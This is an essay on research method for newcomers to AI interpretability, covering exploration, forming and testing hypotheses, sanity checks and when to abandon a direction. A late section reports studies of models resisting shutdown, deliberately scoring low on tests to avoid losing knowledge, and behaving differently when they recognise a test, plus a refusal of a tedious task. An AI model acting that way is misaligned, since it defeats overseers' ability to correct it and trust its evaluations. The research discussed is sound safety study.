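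The commenter preferred Bernstein's slides, in which he warns that nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch when nothing works. Bernstein thinks velocity is a better measure than progress of how a student is doing there. By velocity he means how much a student has explored in a week, even if they end up no closer to a result. If a student has tried many creative ideas and all of them failed, Bernstein says he will be thrilled, because their velocity was high even though they made little progress. He worries more about students who become fixated on one idea, and often recommends exploring several in parallel.

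Steinhardt agrees that one failure proves little. He points out that someone who says "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out X. If an approach has three steps that have to fit together, with ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations. At ten experiments a day, trying them all would take 100 working days.

He concludes instead that speed alone will not get a researcher through 1,000 combinations. When an attempt fails, he asks why and looks for a reason that would rule out many others. That reason has to be a solid argument, not just a feeling of pessimism. He once spent months on different approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the data to see this within the first couple of weeks. Working faster would not have prevented that mistake if every new approach had the same flaw.

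A ceiling can sometimes provide evidence against a whole family of methods, which the commenter thought an experiment could not do. If the monitor misses flaws even with the honest program beside the sabotaged one, that counts against the monitors that would have to work without the honest program. Other ideas have no convenient ceiling. For example, if the idea is that a new kind of training would make models more honest, a researcher can't fake the training's result without assuming the answer. The commenter's objection is strongest for ideas like this, and the best a short project can do is probably to try several quite different versions.

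In his lecture *Vectoring in Research*, Bernstein tells students to list their open questions, rank them by importance and uncertainty, and answer the most critical one in about a week. Unlike Steinhardt, he does not account for how long each question would take to answer, so a student could spend a week on the most critical question when a ten-minute check of a less critical one would have ended the project.

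Careful ordering is most useful to the newcomers for the parts that the project cannot do without. A model may well be unable to write subtle flaws, and checking takes a morning, so they should check this before starting on the 500 tasks. Only one prompt has to work, and the pair will learn more that morning from trying five very different prompts than from polishing the first one.

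## Deciding when to narrow onto a hypothesis

A researcher can explore an open question indefinitely, because there is always another plot to make. At some point they have to pick one claim and spend days on it instead of minutes. Nanda's test for when to do this, in *How I Think About My Research Process*, is whether they can write down a hypothesis they find interesting and have some idea of what evidence would show it to be true or false.

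His example moves from "What changes in a language model during chat training?" to the claim that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. He doesn't describe the steps in between, but a plausible route starts with the newcomer's first-day finding that a base model and its chat version disagree mainly at the start of an answer. Real models show the same pattern. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of a small model and measured a gap more than three times as large over the first few words of an answer as over the whole answer. The model processes the marker just before those words, and the marker has no content of its own, so it is a natural place to look for whatever the model has worked out about the request.

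The claim passes all three parts of the test. It fits in a sentence. If it is true, anyone who wants to know how a model interpreted a long request can look in one place instead of hundreds. A researcher can also say what would count against it. She could copy the marker's activations from a request about cats into a run on a request about tax. If the model relies on a summary stored there, the answer should drift towards cats, so an unchanged answer would be evidence against the claim.

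Minder and colleagues found good reason to look at these markers. About 40% of the concepts they found only in the chat model were active mainly on the markers that structure a conversation. They also fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, keeping the chat model's own activations only at the markers. This closed roughly half the gap over the first few words. Something important happens at the markers, although the experiment doesn't show that it is a summary.

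### A vague hunch and a trivial claim

Some hunches feel more precise than they are. After her first day, the newcomer might believe that chat training adds no new abilities and only brings out what the base model already had. The idea fits in one sentence and plenty of people would care about it, but if the base model answers a question, she will count that as support, and if it fails, she can say she hasn't found the right prompt yet. Minder and colleagues note that earlier studies proposed much the same idea, and that conclusive evidence for it "remains elusive".

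She can make the hunch testable by specifying the conditions. For example, she could predict that with the same five lines of dialogue before each question, the base model will correctly answer at least 80 of 100 new questions that the chat model gets right. A score of 50 would count against the hunch. If she can't name any score that would count against it, she is still exploring.

The opposite problem is a claim that is precise but not worth a project. Minder and colleagues observed that activations tend to be larger in the chat model than in the base model. The newcomer could test this in ten minutes and would probably find it true, but few people would do anything differently as a result. The paper mentions it in a footnote to explain why one plot leans to the right.

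A small claim can still matter. Nanda's guess about one neuron in the Othello network mattered because it suggested why linear probes had failed on the whole board.

Experienced researchers can also spend months on precise claims of doubtful importance. For much of 2024, Nanda's team worked on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's activations down into a few active concepts. The team measured how accurately those concepts could rebuild the original activations, and found designs that did so more accurately. Each improvement was easy to state and test, but it was unclear what greater accuracy meant for anyone using the technique. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more when it began asking what the technique was good for. One prediction was that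 classifiers built on these concepts would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

### Reasons to wait

The best reason to keep exploring is a result that the favoured hypothesis doesn't explain. Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary of concepts for two models, here a base model and its chat-trained version, and gives each concept a direction in each model. Earlier work had found concepts whose direction in the base model had shrunk to zero length, and the natural explanation was that chat training had created them. This hypothesis was specific and interesting, and it had quantitative support.

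But when the team looked at what activated these concepts, relatively few of them made sense. The training method could make a concept look unique to the chat model when it wasn't, in two ways. It penalised the length of every direction, so it could shrink a concept's direction in the base model to zero even though the concept was weakly present there. It could also represent the base model's version with a different combination of dictionary entries. The team checked 3,176 concepts that had seemed unique to the chat model and found that most were not. Someone who had already assumed that chat training created these concepts could have spent weeks naming ones it hadn't created. A different training method largely removed the problem, at least in the middle layers of the small models the team studied.

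A newcomer would be unlikely to list either alternative as a hypothesis on the first day. Narrowing early is a problem because a researcher can compare only the explanations they have already thought of.

Having a hypothesis may also change what people notice. Felin and colleagues describe a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for nodules in lung scans missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They think this shows little about blindness, and that radiologists asked to look for something unusual would presumably have found it. The result is still a reason to be careful about when to settle on a question, since the question determines what a person looks for.

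There is less evidence that people become attached to their first idea. In the student experiment, Yanai and Lercher found that students with hypotheses to test were about twice as likely to give up early or not attempt the exercise, which might suggest that a hypothesis makes the rest of the data seem unimportant. With 44 students, though, the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). Most of the evidence for attachment comes from what supervisors such as Nanda have seen in beginners.

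### Reasons to narrow early

Researchers never reach a point where they can explain everything. Yanai and Lercher, who argue for open exploration, admit that a researcher never really finishes analysing a dataset and just decides to stop. A newcomer who waits to explain every anomaly before narrowing onto a hypothesis will still be exploring when the project ends.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper test takes four days and the newcomer gives her best guess a 30% chance of being true. If every failure put her back where she started, she would need about 13 days on average to reach a claim that held up (4/0.3). Exploring for an extra day before each test would make every attempt five days long, so it would be worth doing if it raised her chance of being right above 37.5%.

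Now suppose she has only eight days left. Without the extra day she has time for two tests, which gives her a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. With it she has time for only one, so the extra day has to raise her chance from 30% to more than 51%. That is a lot to ask of one day. (A convincing negative result is worth something too, which makes waiting look slightly worse still.)

The other argument is that guesses improve exploration. Felin and colleagues quote a letter in which Charles Darwin mocked the idea that geologists should observe and not theorise. He wrote that at that rate a man might as well go into a gravel pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours. Nanda suggested in The Inside View that two hypotheses might be the ideal number to have in mind.

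An early hypothesis also doesn't have to keep researchers from noticing other things in their data. Yanai and Lercher describe how their group assembled data on the evolution of *E. coli* to support an idea about how bacteria adapt in steps. They kept looking at the rest of the data and noticed something they found much more interesting, that each of more than 3,000 metabolic innovations had needed at most one transfer of DNA from another organism.

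It is easy to explore for too long without noticing, because the work still feels productive. A newcomer has probably waited too long to commit to a hypothesis if her last ten log entries are all about the same guess and she knows which experiment would test it, but she keeps plotting other things first.

### Guessing without committing

These arguments conflict much less if guessing and committing to a hypothesis are separate decisions. A guess that takes ten minutes to check doesn't need to be interesting or carefully worded. If the newcomer suspects that the base model fails on long requests, she can try five long ones. She doesn't need a control group, and if she is wrong, she has lost ten minutes and learned something about the model.

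When she commits to a hypothesis, she spends the next several days on it. She builds a dataset for it, chooses comparisons that could prove it wrong, and leaves other leads alone. The three-part test matters at this point because a 20% chance of being right is enough to justify a ten-minute check, but it is a poor reason to spend a week unless the answer would be important either way.

Even a bold idea can start as a quick guess. When Nanda first suspected that the Othello network recorded "mine" and "theirs", his instinct was to examine many more neurons before going further. Instead he trained a rough probe straight away, without looking for the best layer or settings, so he had put little effort into the idea before the probe worked.

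### Proxy tasks and the two-week limit

In December 2025, Nanda's team set out a stricter approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They ask researchers to tie their work to a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal that can't yet be tested directly.

The team's main example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task is to stop Sonnet 4.5 from doing so.

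When a project aims to understand something, its proxy task can be a single prediction that a change to the model will have a particular effect. Nanda's team wants this prediction to be about more than the field's own concepts. Showing that steering along a direction makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that an internal component seems to represent awareness of being tested. Swapping the markers between the cat and tax requests would qualify, because the prediction is about what the model writes.

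Some researchers start with a task. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang set out to train a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed, but they kept working on the same task until one succeeded. Other researchers find their task during the project. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make up facts when they found components that seemed to track whether the model recognised a name. They then showed that steering with these components could make the model invent an answer, or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

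For projects driven by curiosity, the team recommends setting the length of the exploration period in advance. Its own target is two weeks, which it calls aggressive. Researchers can ignore proxy tasks during that time. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would show whether they have found something real, and they may choose it to fit their findings. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, they should try another approach or project. They may extend the exploration only once, for another fixed period.

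A newcomer can't copy the two weeks directly, because a whole sprint lasts one to two weeks. The team says the right length depends on how long experiments take and how many people are involved. Nanda says researchers often spend over half of a project working out what is going on. Four or five days therefore seems a reasonable upper limit on exploration in a ten-day sprint, though nobody has tested either figure.

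The approach largely keeps the stages Nanda described in April 2025. Exploration still comes before testing, and in a curiosity-driven project the researcher introduces the proxy task at about the point where they would have settled on a hypothesis anyway. The approach adds a time limit and a firmer standard for what counts as "interesting", which the April version left to the researcher's judgement. Projects that start from a task differ more from the April version because researchers choose the measure of success before exploring, but they still have to explore ways of achieving it.

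*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the approach, warns that the more researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. In an example from Nanda's team, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The team guards against this by asking whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. The danger is greater for a team that spends months raising a score than for a newcomer who makes one prediction and checks it.

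A commenter made a more basic objection, that choosing work this way steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They think too many researchers already prefer it, though they base this on impression rather than a count. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but is also wary of focusing on them earlier. These serious arguments about how a field should divide its effort matter less to someone with ten days, who loses little by pausing on day five to ask what the work could predict.

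### When the hypothesis came too soon

A hypothesis was premature if the results don't clearly count for or against it, or if the researcher keeps adjusting the definition to fit the results. A hypothesis that turns out to be false wasn't necessarily premature, since the purpose of the test was to find that out.

The researcher then returns to exploring, but rarely has to start over. Suppose the newcomer swaps the markers between the cat and tax requests, and each answer stays on its original subject. But when she swaps them between a harmful request and a harmless one, the model refuses the harmless one. "Summary" was the wrong description of what the marker holds, but the marker does affect the response, so she can go back to asking what the model stores there.

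The concepts that Minder and colleagues found only in the chat model suggest an alternative. Several concern refusal, and others respond to false statements by the user or to the length of reply the user wants. Perhaps the marker holds the kind of reply the request calls for rather than its topic. This would explain both of her results. It also predicts that swapping markers between a request for one sentence and a request for a full page would change the length of the answers.

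She can't use the old results to confirm the new idea, because they suggested it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a paper on avoiding false discoveries, explains that a scientist who revises a hypothesis after a failed test needs independent data for the next one. She could set some data aside before exploring, but an ordinary held-out set is good for only one test. If she tested five false hypotheses on five independent sets, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed. Reusing one set adds a further problem, because she can base each new hypothesis on what the last test revealed.

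New data is often quick to get in this field, since a language model can write 200 new requests in a few minutes. But the newcomer still has to read them, because if every harmful request again contains a violent word, the new data will have the same flaw that skewed her refusal probe.

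## Testing the hypothesis

In the understanding stage, a researcher who has committed to a hypothesis tries to become convinced that it is true or false. This takes less evidence than persuading other people. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda explains that outsiders are more sceptical and haven't seen what the researcher has seen. A researcher who has read 300 of a model's answers can reasonably trust a check on 30 more, but a stranger would want to see the answers and know how the researcher chose them.

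The lower bar means a researcher can put off a lot of work, such as repeating the result on four other models. But Nanda warns newcomers that feeling sure of a claim is very different from the claim being true. He wants researchers to become so good at attacking their own ideas that any idea that holds up is probably right. A shallow check is enough for a side claim that is unimportant or seemed likely all along.

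### Imagining that the claim is true

Nanda's ideal experiment separates several plausible hypotheses, confirms a prediction that wasn't obvious, and is practical to run. He says few experiments do all of this. To find one, he imagines that the hypothesis is true, thinks through what else would follow, and looks for a consequence he can test.

If the newcomer is right that the end-of-turn marker encodes the kind of reply a request calls for, swapping the marker's activations between a request for a one-sentence answer and a request for a full-page answer should swap the lengths of the answers. A probe on those activations should also predict an answer's length before the model starts writing it.

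The probe is the weaker test, because traces of the words "in one sentence" could reach the marker even if the model never uses them there.

To choose between experiments, she writes down two rival explanations. One is that the marker only holds a decision about whether to refuse. The other is that overwriting activations just disrupts the model, and that a disrupted model tends to refuse.

| Markers she swaps | If the marker holds the kind of reply | If it holds only whether to refuse | If swapping just disrupts the model |
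|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | The model refuses the harmless one | The model refuses the harmless one | The model refuses the harmless one |
| One-sentence and full-page requests | The lengths swap | No change | More refusals or garbled answers |
| Two one-sentence requests on different topics | No change | No change | More refusals or garbled answers |

She has already run the first swap, but it can't help her choose between the three explanations because they all predict the same result. The second swap distinguishes between them. The third is a control that should have no effect unless swapping is itself harmful. She could run both new swaps in an afternoon.

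Filling in the other columns matters most, because it is easy to check whether a result fits a favourite hypothesis and forget to check whether it fits the others just as well. Even if the lengths swap, the marker might hold something that usually goes with length, such as the question's difficulty. She could test that next with hard questions that need short answers.

### Why exciting results are more often false

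Nanda tells newcomers to treat their own excitement about a result as a reason to doubt it. The argument is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after seeing evidence. If p is the chance that the claim was true beforehand, s the chance that a true claim passes the test, and f the chance that a false one passes, then

P(true, given a pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of dull claims are true but only 10% of exciting ones are, because an exciting claim usually contradicts what people had good reason to expect. Suppose also that the test passes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

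Out of 100 dull claims, 40 true ones and 5 false ones pass the test, so a dull claim that passes has an 89% chance of being true. Out of 100 exciting claims, 8 true ones and 9 false ones pass, so an exciting claim that passes is slightly more likely to be false than true.

Extra checking is also more useful for the exciting claim. If the researcher improves the test so that only 2% of false claims pass, the probability that a passing claim is true rises from 89% to 98% for the dull claim and from 47% to 82% for the exciting one. Passing a second, equally good test would raise the exciting claim's probability to 88%, but only if the two tests go wrong for different reasons.

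The argument applies to results that are exciting because they are surprising. An expected result can also be exciting because it matters, and its importance doesn't make it less likely to be true. Surprising results are sometimes right too, as Nanda's Othello weekend shows. But people who run ten experiments a day will naturally get excited about the most striking result, which is also the one most likely to be partly due to luck or a bug.

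### Quick sanity checks

A false claim often passes a test because of an ordinary mistake, so it makes sense to look for one before trying to explain a strange result. Researchers can read a typical example and a few of the oddest ones, and check the average and spread of the main numbers. If the model is acting as an agent, running commands on a computer, they can count how many commands it ran and how many worked. Sometimes an agent fails because the software around it is broken. Researchers have also accidentally run experiments on reasoning models with the reasoning switched off.

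Open models are designed for conversations in a particular format, which varies from model to model. The wrong format may make a model only slightly worse, which is hard to notice. The newcomer's project is about one marker in that format, so she should first check that she is using the right one for her model.

One example involves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With ten discs, it takes at least 1,023 moves. When asked to write them all out, Claude Opus 4 refused, calling the task "extremely tedious and error prone", but its response showed that it could implement the algorithm. Anyone who read the response would have known not to treat a score of zero as good evidence that the model couldn't follow the procedure.

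Another quick check is to look for a basic correlation. Suppose a researcher thinks weaker models get caught doing a secret side task because they mention it in their output. She can search the outputs for phrases such as "hidden task" and compare how often the models get caught when these phrases appear and when they don't. If the rates are about the same, her explanation is probably wrong, or at least incomplete.

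A small made-up example can also test a mathematical claim. For instance, two coins are enough to show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which researchers often use to measure how far apart two models' predictions are, is not a real distance. The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51, but in the other direction it is 0.37, and a real distance would be the same both ways.

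These checks are useful because they are fast, which researchers can easily forget. Having another AI grade every output might take half an hour, which is too long if a keyword search would reveal the same mistake. A researcher has gone too far if, three hours into a planned five-minute check, they are building a pipeline to classify every possible variable. The pipeline may be worth building eventually, but it will have bugs of its own.

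### Trying to break the claim

Nanda suggests that researchers set a timer for five minutes before testing a hypothesis and list ways it could be false. They then design experiments to check the most plausible ones. He says one of the most common reasons he dismisses a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. People who find it hard to doubt their own work can imagine an obnoxious sceptic who rejects every argument, and ask what would leave that person with nothing to say.

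The simple explanation for a result is often that an easier method would have worked as well, so the researcher needs a real baseline. Someone who makes a model more cheerful by steering its activations should compare the result with what she gets by instructing the model to be cheerful. The comparison also has to be fair. If she spends two days tuning the steering and two minutes on the instruction, steering may do better only because she worked harder on it.

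If a method has several parts, she can remove them one at a time and see whether it still works. This matters because a method can work for a different reason from the one its inventors give. RMU, a technique for making a model lose dangerous knowledge, was supposed to depend on a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, as long as the added vector was large enough to break the model. Swapping in a random direction is an easy experiment, and the newcomer could run a similar one on her marker by pasting in activations from an unrelated request.

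She should also choose the examples she reads at random. After a week on a project, she will best remember the answers that fit her hypothesis, and she may think they are typical. Twenty random answers are a better guide. A single good example can be enough if she only claims that something happens at least once.

Finally, before she sees the data, she can write each prediction in her log as a single dated line, such as "swapping markers will at least halve the long answers". Otherwise, she may later mistake an explanation she made up after the fact for a prediction.

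Most of these safeguards take between a minute and an afternoon. They come from experience, and Nanda doesn't report how many errors they catch. A fair baseline can take longer, but a newcomer who claims that a method works can't really leave it out.

### A model that resisted being shut down

The earlier shutdown case began with a 2025 report from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The models it tested were partway through a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

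One explanation was that the models valued their own survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated a more mundane one in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The user had asked the models to finish the problems but also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and perhaps it was unclear to the models which request mattered more.

The team built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and started by reading its reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. Its reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, including in 89% of the episodes where it failed to comply after the warning.

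Written reasoning can be misleading, so the team also tested what each explanation predicted. If the model resisted shutdown because it was confused about priorities, it should stop resisting when told clearly that shutdown came first. It should also stop if the shutdown was moved to after it had finished, even with the original instructions. If it resisted because of a strong survival drive, it should still resist in both cases, and most clearly if it learned that it was about to be wiped and replaced.

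| Version of the experiment | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown might come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 episodes. The team then tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and found no resistance in 500 episodes of each. This check was useful because the team had adjusted the wording while watching Gemini and might have found a prompt that worked only on that model.

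The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the team counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including harmless attempts to submit answers early. In the clearer prompt, the team ranked the instructions and also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. The jump from 84% to 100% therefore doesn't show how much the ranking helped by itself.

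Complete compliance also doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival. A model might prefer to stay on but care more about following a clear instruction, and would then comply every time. Google DeepMind accepts this and concludes that the environment has too many other influences on the model's behaviour to provide good evidence of self-preservation.

### What the critics said

Palisade ran a follow-up and found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it also worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that small changes in instructions have large effects.

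Other findings fit their explanation less well. Palisade found more resistance when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put a model's general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade also tested more difficult maths problems, to check whether the easy originals had led Gemini to treat the task as a possible puzzle, but this made almost no difference.

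Palisade's researchers also said they had never claimed that the models wanted to survive. They thought the models resisted shutdown largely because of a drive to complete tasks, and Nanda agreed. The experiments count against a popular interpretation of Palisade's result more than against Palisade's own.

One reader objected that this drive was the worrying part. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model that works this out for a maths quiz could do the same for other tasks, and developers can't write an instruction for every case. Nanda replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model resists shutdown only because of the task in its prompt, a sentence in the prompt can fix this, but a goal that persisted across conversations would be much more dangerous. This experiment can't settle their disagreement about how far instructions could control more capable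 models.

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated part of the study. Using Palisade's code, the participant found that o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade had reported 23.4%, and the gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. With clearer instructions, modelled on Google DeepMind's prompts, the rate fell to 0 in 100. The true rate could still be up to about 3%, but the test shows that the clearer instructions also work in Palisade's environment, and that a newcomer can check a claim like this in a week.

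The same method led to a stronger claim in 2026. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied models that deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. The models read in a document that if they scored above 50%, their developers would not release them and would remove their knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek's R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like an attempt to avoid these consequences.

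R1's reasoning suggested another explanation. The prompt said the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often took this as a request to score low enough for release. Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and made the document less likely to read as an instruction. R1's rate fell to 4–7%, close to the rate of ordinary errors. The same changes reduced o3's rate from about 32% to zero. Gerson and Aditya wrote that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models.

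A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. He argued that some change to a prompt can probably make almost any bad behaviour disappear, so its disappearance doesn't show that confusion was the only cause. His team had tested many prompts without the confusing sentence. With many of them, o3 still did badly on purpose when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose its knowledge, but not when the consequence was unrelated. Confusion caused by that sentence can't explain this pattern. The authors accepted that the data resolved their objection and that they had worded their conclusion about o3 too strongly, though they remained confident about R1.

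## How soon a newcomer should abandon a direction

When a project goes badly, a researcher can drop an experiment, an approach, a hypothesis or the whole direction. People call all four "pivoting", which makes advice to pivot early sound more drastic than it usually is.

The newcomer studying the end-of-turn marker could face each of these decisions. If she swaps the marker's activations at one layer and nothing changes, she can drop that experiment and try another layer within minutes. If swapping has no effect at any layer, she can drop the approach and use probes or reworded prompts instead. When the answers about cats and tax stayed on their original subjects, she dropped the hypothesis that the marker summarises the topic and replaced it with a better one. She would be abandoning the direction only if she stopped asking what the marker stores.

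Dropping an experiment, a hypothesis or a whole direction requires different evidence in each case. A bug is enough reason to drop an experiment, and a sound test that contradicts a hypothesis is enough reason to drop the hypothesis. But results rarely refute a question, so the case for abandoning a direction depends on what else the researcher could do with the time. Beginners who treat these as one decision may give up on a whole topic because one probe failed, or keep rewriting a probe when the real problem is that nobody would care about the answer.

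### Nanda's time limits

Nanda's 2025 guide for newcomers sets limits for changing approach and for changing direction.

| Project | What has happened | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-project | Two hours without learning anything | Change approach |
| Mini-project | Two or three approaches were dead ends | Feel free to pick another problem |
| Larger project | More than five hours without learning anything new | Probably change approach |
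| Larger project | More than two days without learning anything new | Seriously consider changing direction |
| Larger project | A one- to two-week sprint has ended | Change direction unless the project is going very well |

All but the last of these limits measure time without learning rather than time without success. A researcher who disproves three of her guesses in one morning has learned something each time, so she has no reason to stop. She is over the limit if her method has worked since Monday but she has learned nothing in that time. Perez takes the same view in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. He counts every experiment that a researcher learns from as a win, and thinks it is fine to change projects once the returns diminish.

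A newcomer can easily count the wrong things as learning. Five hours spent getting a software library to install will teach them something, but nothing about the model. Nanda doesn't say whether such hours count towards the limit. They are probably a reason to ask for help rather than switch questions, since switching wouldn't fix the installation. For the testing stage, *How I Think About My Research Process* suggests a stricter check: "what am I learning and is it relevant?" The time limits, like the hourly timer, won't stop someone who keeps learning a little about something that doesn't matter. The two-week cap on exploration in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* will, because it applies even to people who are learning every day.

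The limits also assume quick experiments. Two hours is enough for 12 ten-minute experiments, but five hours isn't enough for one that runs all night. People with slow experiments would do better to set their limit in results rather than hours.

Nanda doesn't explain why larger projects get more time. One plausible reason is that the researcher has chosen the problem more carefully by then and has already used up the easy experiments. The exact numbers come from his experience, and he doesn't report comparing a two-hour limit with, say, a four-hour one. His wording is also fairly mild, and he makes leaving the default only at the end of a sprint, when a researcher needs a reason to stay.

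### The argument for quitting early

The argument for such short limits has five premises, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

Newcomers usually start with poor ideas. In *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes Alice, a bright young person who spends months on her first big idea. Sometimes this works, but more often it doesn't. Experienced researchers have guessed, without counting, that at least 80% of beginners' ideas are bad.

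Some beginners have good ideas, and experts can be wrong about which ones they are. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. But neural networks would have survived if one beginner had dropped them after two weeks, and it does far more harm when a whole field gives up on an idea. The argument for abandoning a direction early also applies less to newcomers who start from a published paper or a mentor's problem, since they aren't working on their own first idea.

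A beginner's enthusiasm is weak evidence too, because people tend to feel conviction before they develop good judgement. A beginner's discouragement is no more reliable, which is a good reason to use a time limit instead of a feeling. The researcher can check the log to see when she last learned something, whatever her mood. Nanda doesn't want people to suppress their enthusiasm entirely, because he thinks it is often useful to pursue something they feel sure about once or twice and discover that they were wrong.

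Early projects are also valuable mainly for what they teach, so a newcomer who abandons one loses little. But someone who always quits after a few days never meets the problems that arise later in a project, and may never practise turning a result into a convincing claim. Nanda also says that hiring managers look for people who have taken projects from start to finish. He suggests treating mini-projects as disposable at first, and later continuing the best sprints and writing them up. This seems right, provided the newcomer finishes at least one project.

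The fourth premise is that new directions are easy to find. Perez says people usually find plenty of exciting projects once they start talking to others about them. A reply in the comments on his post goes further, arguing that language model researchers should rarely be stuck for long because the field moves so fast that there is easier work elsewhere. Newcomers often feel that ideas are scarce, and *Touch reality as soon as possible*, a post on machine learning research, lists this "idea scarcity" among the reasons they put off testing their ideas. If Alice thinks she will never have another good idea, she may be reluctant to run an experiment that might refute this one.

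Even when a new idea is easy to find, starting on it takes time, because the researcher has to read new papers, build a new dataset and get a feel for a different problem. If that takes a day and a half, one switch uses up 15% of a ten-day sprint and three use up 45%. She can save time by moving to a nearby question that uses the same model and code. She can also keep a list of odd results and idle questions as she works, and Nanda recommends setting aside an hour to write down at least 20 ideas. With a list, she can compare her current project with a real alternative.

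Finally, the argument assumes that experiments are fast enough for a lack of results to be evidence against a direction. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 50% chance that her direction contains something she could find. If it does, each experiment has a 20% chance of revealing it. The chance that there is anything to find falls to 39% after two experiments without results, and to about 6% after 12.

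This calculation treats the experiments as independent, and they may not be. In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2020) warns that one wrong detail can hide every sign that an idea works. If the same bug affects all 12 experiments, they provide little more evidence than one. The newcomer can partly address this by testing her setup on something that ought to work. If her probe can't tell French text from English, the fault is almost certainly in her code. If it can, the 12 blank results mean more, though she still won't know whether her approach is wrong or the problem is hard. Formal models of persistence start from this ambiguity.

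Together, these premises make a strong case for abandoning a direction early if a newcomer is testing her own idea with ten-minute experiments and has several other ideas waiting, but the case is much weaker if her mentor chose the problem and her experiments run overnight.

### Research as a lean startup

The "lean startup" approach to research gives another reason to change direction, even when nothing has failed. Startup founders expect their first product idea to be bad, so they show customers a minimal version and change it based on the response. For a researcher, the customers are the people who might use the work. A beginner writes down at least ten ideas, asks someone more senior to rank the best few, and notices which questions interest other people.

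For example, a PhD student in AI governance (the study of how companies and governments should manage AI) spent a day collecting Twitter reactions to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, an early language model, instead of doing what they were supposed to do. Colleagues were so interested that the student turned the list into a case study for the PhD, then moved on to related questions.

The same student later had a rough idea about how developers should give people access to AI systems. The first reactions were lukewarm, but the student wrote a draft anyway, and then people became excited. Someone following the approach strictly would have dropped the idea after the first reactions. The student's explanation is that people with more experience can trust their own ideas a little more.

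Other people's interest in a question shows that they want an answer, but not that the researcher can find one. Critics also point out that using this interest as a guide rewards work that appeals to senior researchers, who may have the wrong priorities. This matters more in governance, where a colleague's reaction may be the quickest feedback available, than in interpretability, where a newcomer can test an idea on the model in minutes. She probably needs colleagues most after she has decided to leave a direction and is choosing the next one.

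### Stopping without ruling anything out

Steinhardt has a much higher standard for rejecting an approach, since he wants a solid argument and not just a feeling. When he feels pessimistic, he looks for that argument, and if he can't find one, he often ends up more optimistic than before.

A mathematician can find such an argument by checking whether the approach proves too much. If the method would work equally well under weaker assumptions for which the result is false, it can't be right. An experimenter can do a similar check. Suppose a newcomer thinks a training method makes models more honest because their scores on an honesty test go up. If the scores go up just as much when she trains the models on random text, the test can't support her claim, and a larger version of the experiment won't help.

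Steinhardt and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because Steinhardt is asking what a researcher may conclude about an approach, while Nanda is asking how long to spend on it. A newcomer can stop after two days without having shown that the approach can't work. She should then write "stopped after two days, not ruled out" in her log instead of "doesn't work", so that she doesn't dismiss a good idea a year later because of two unsuccessful days.

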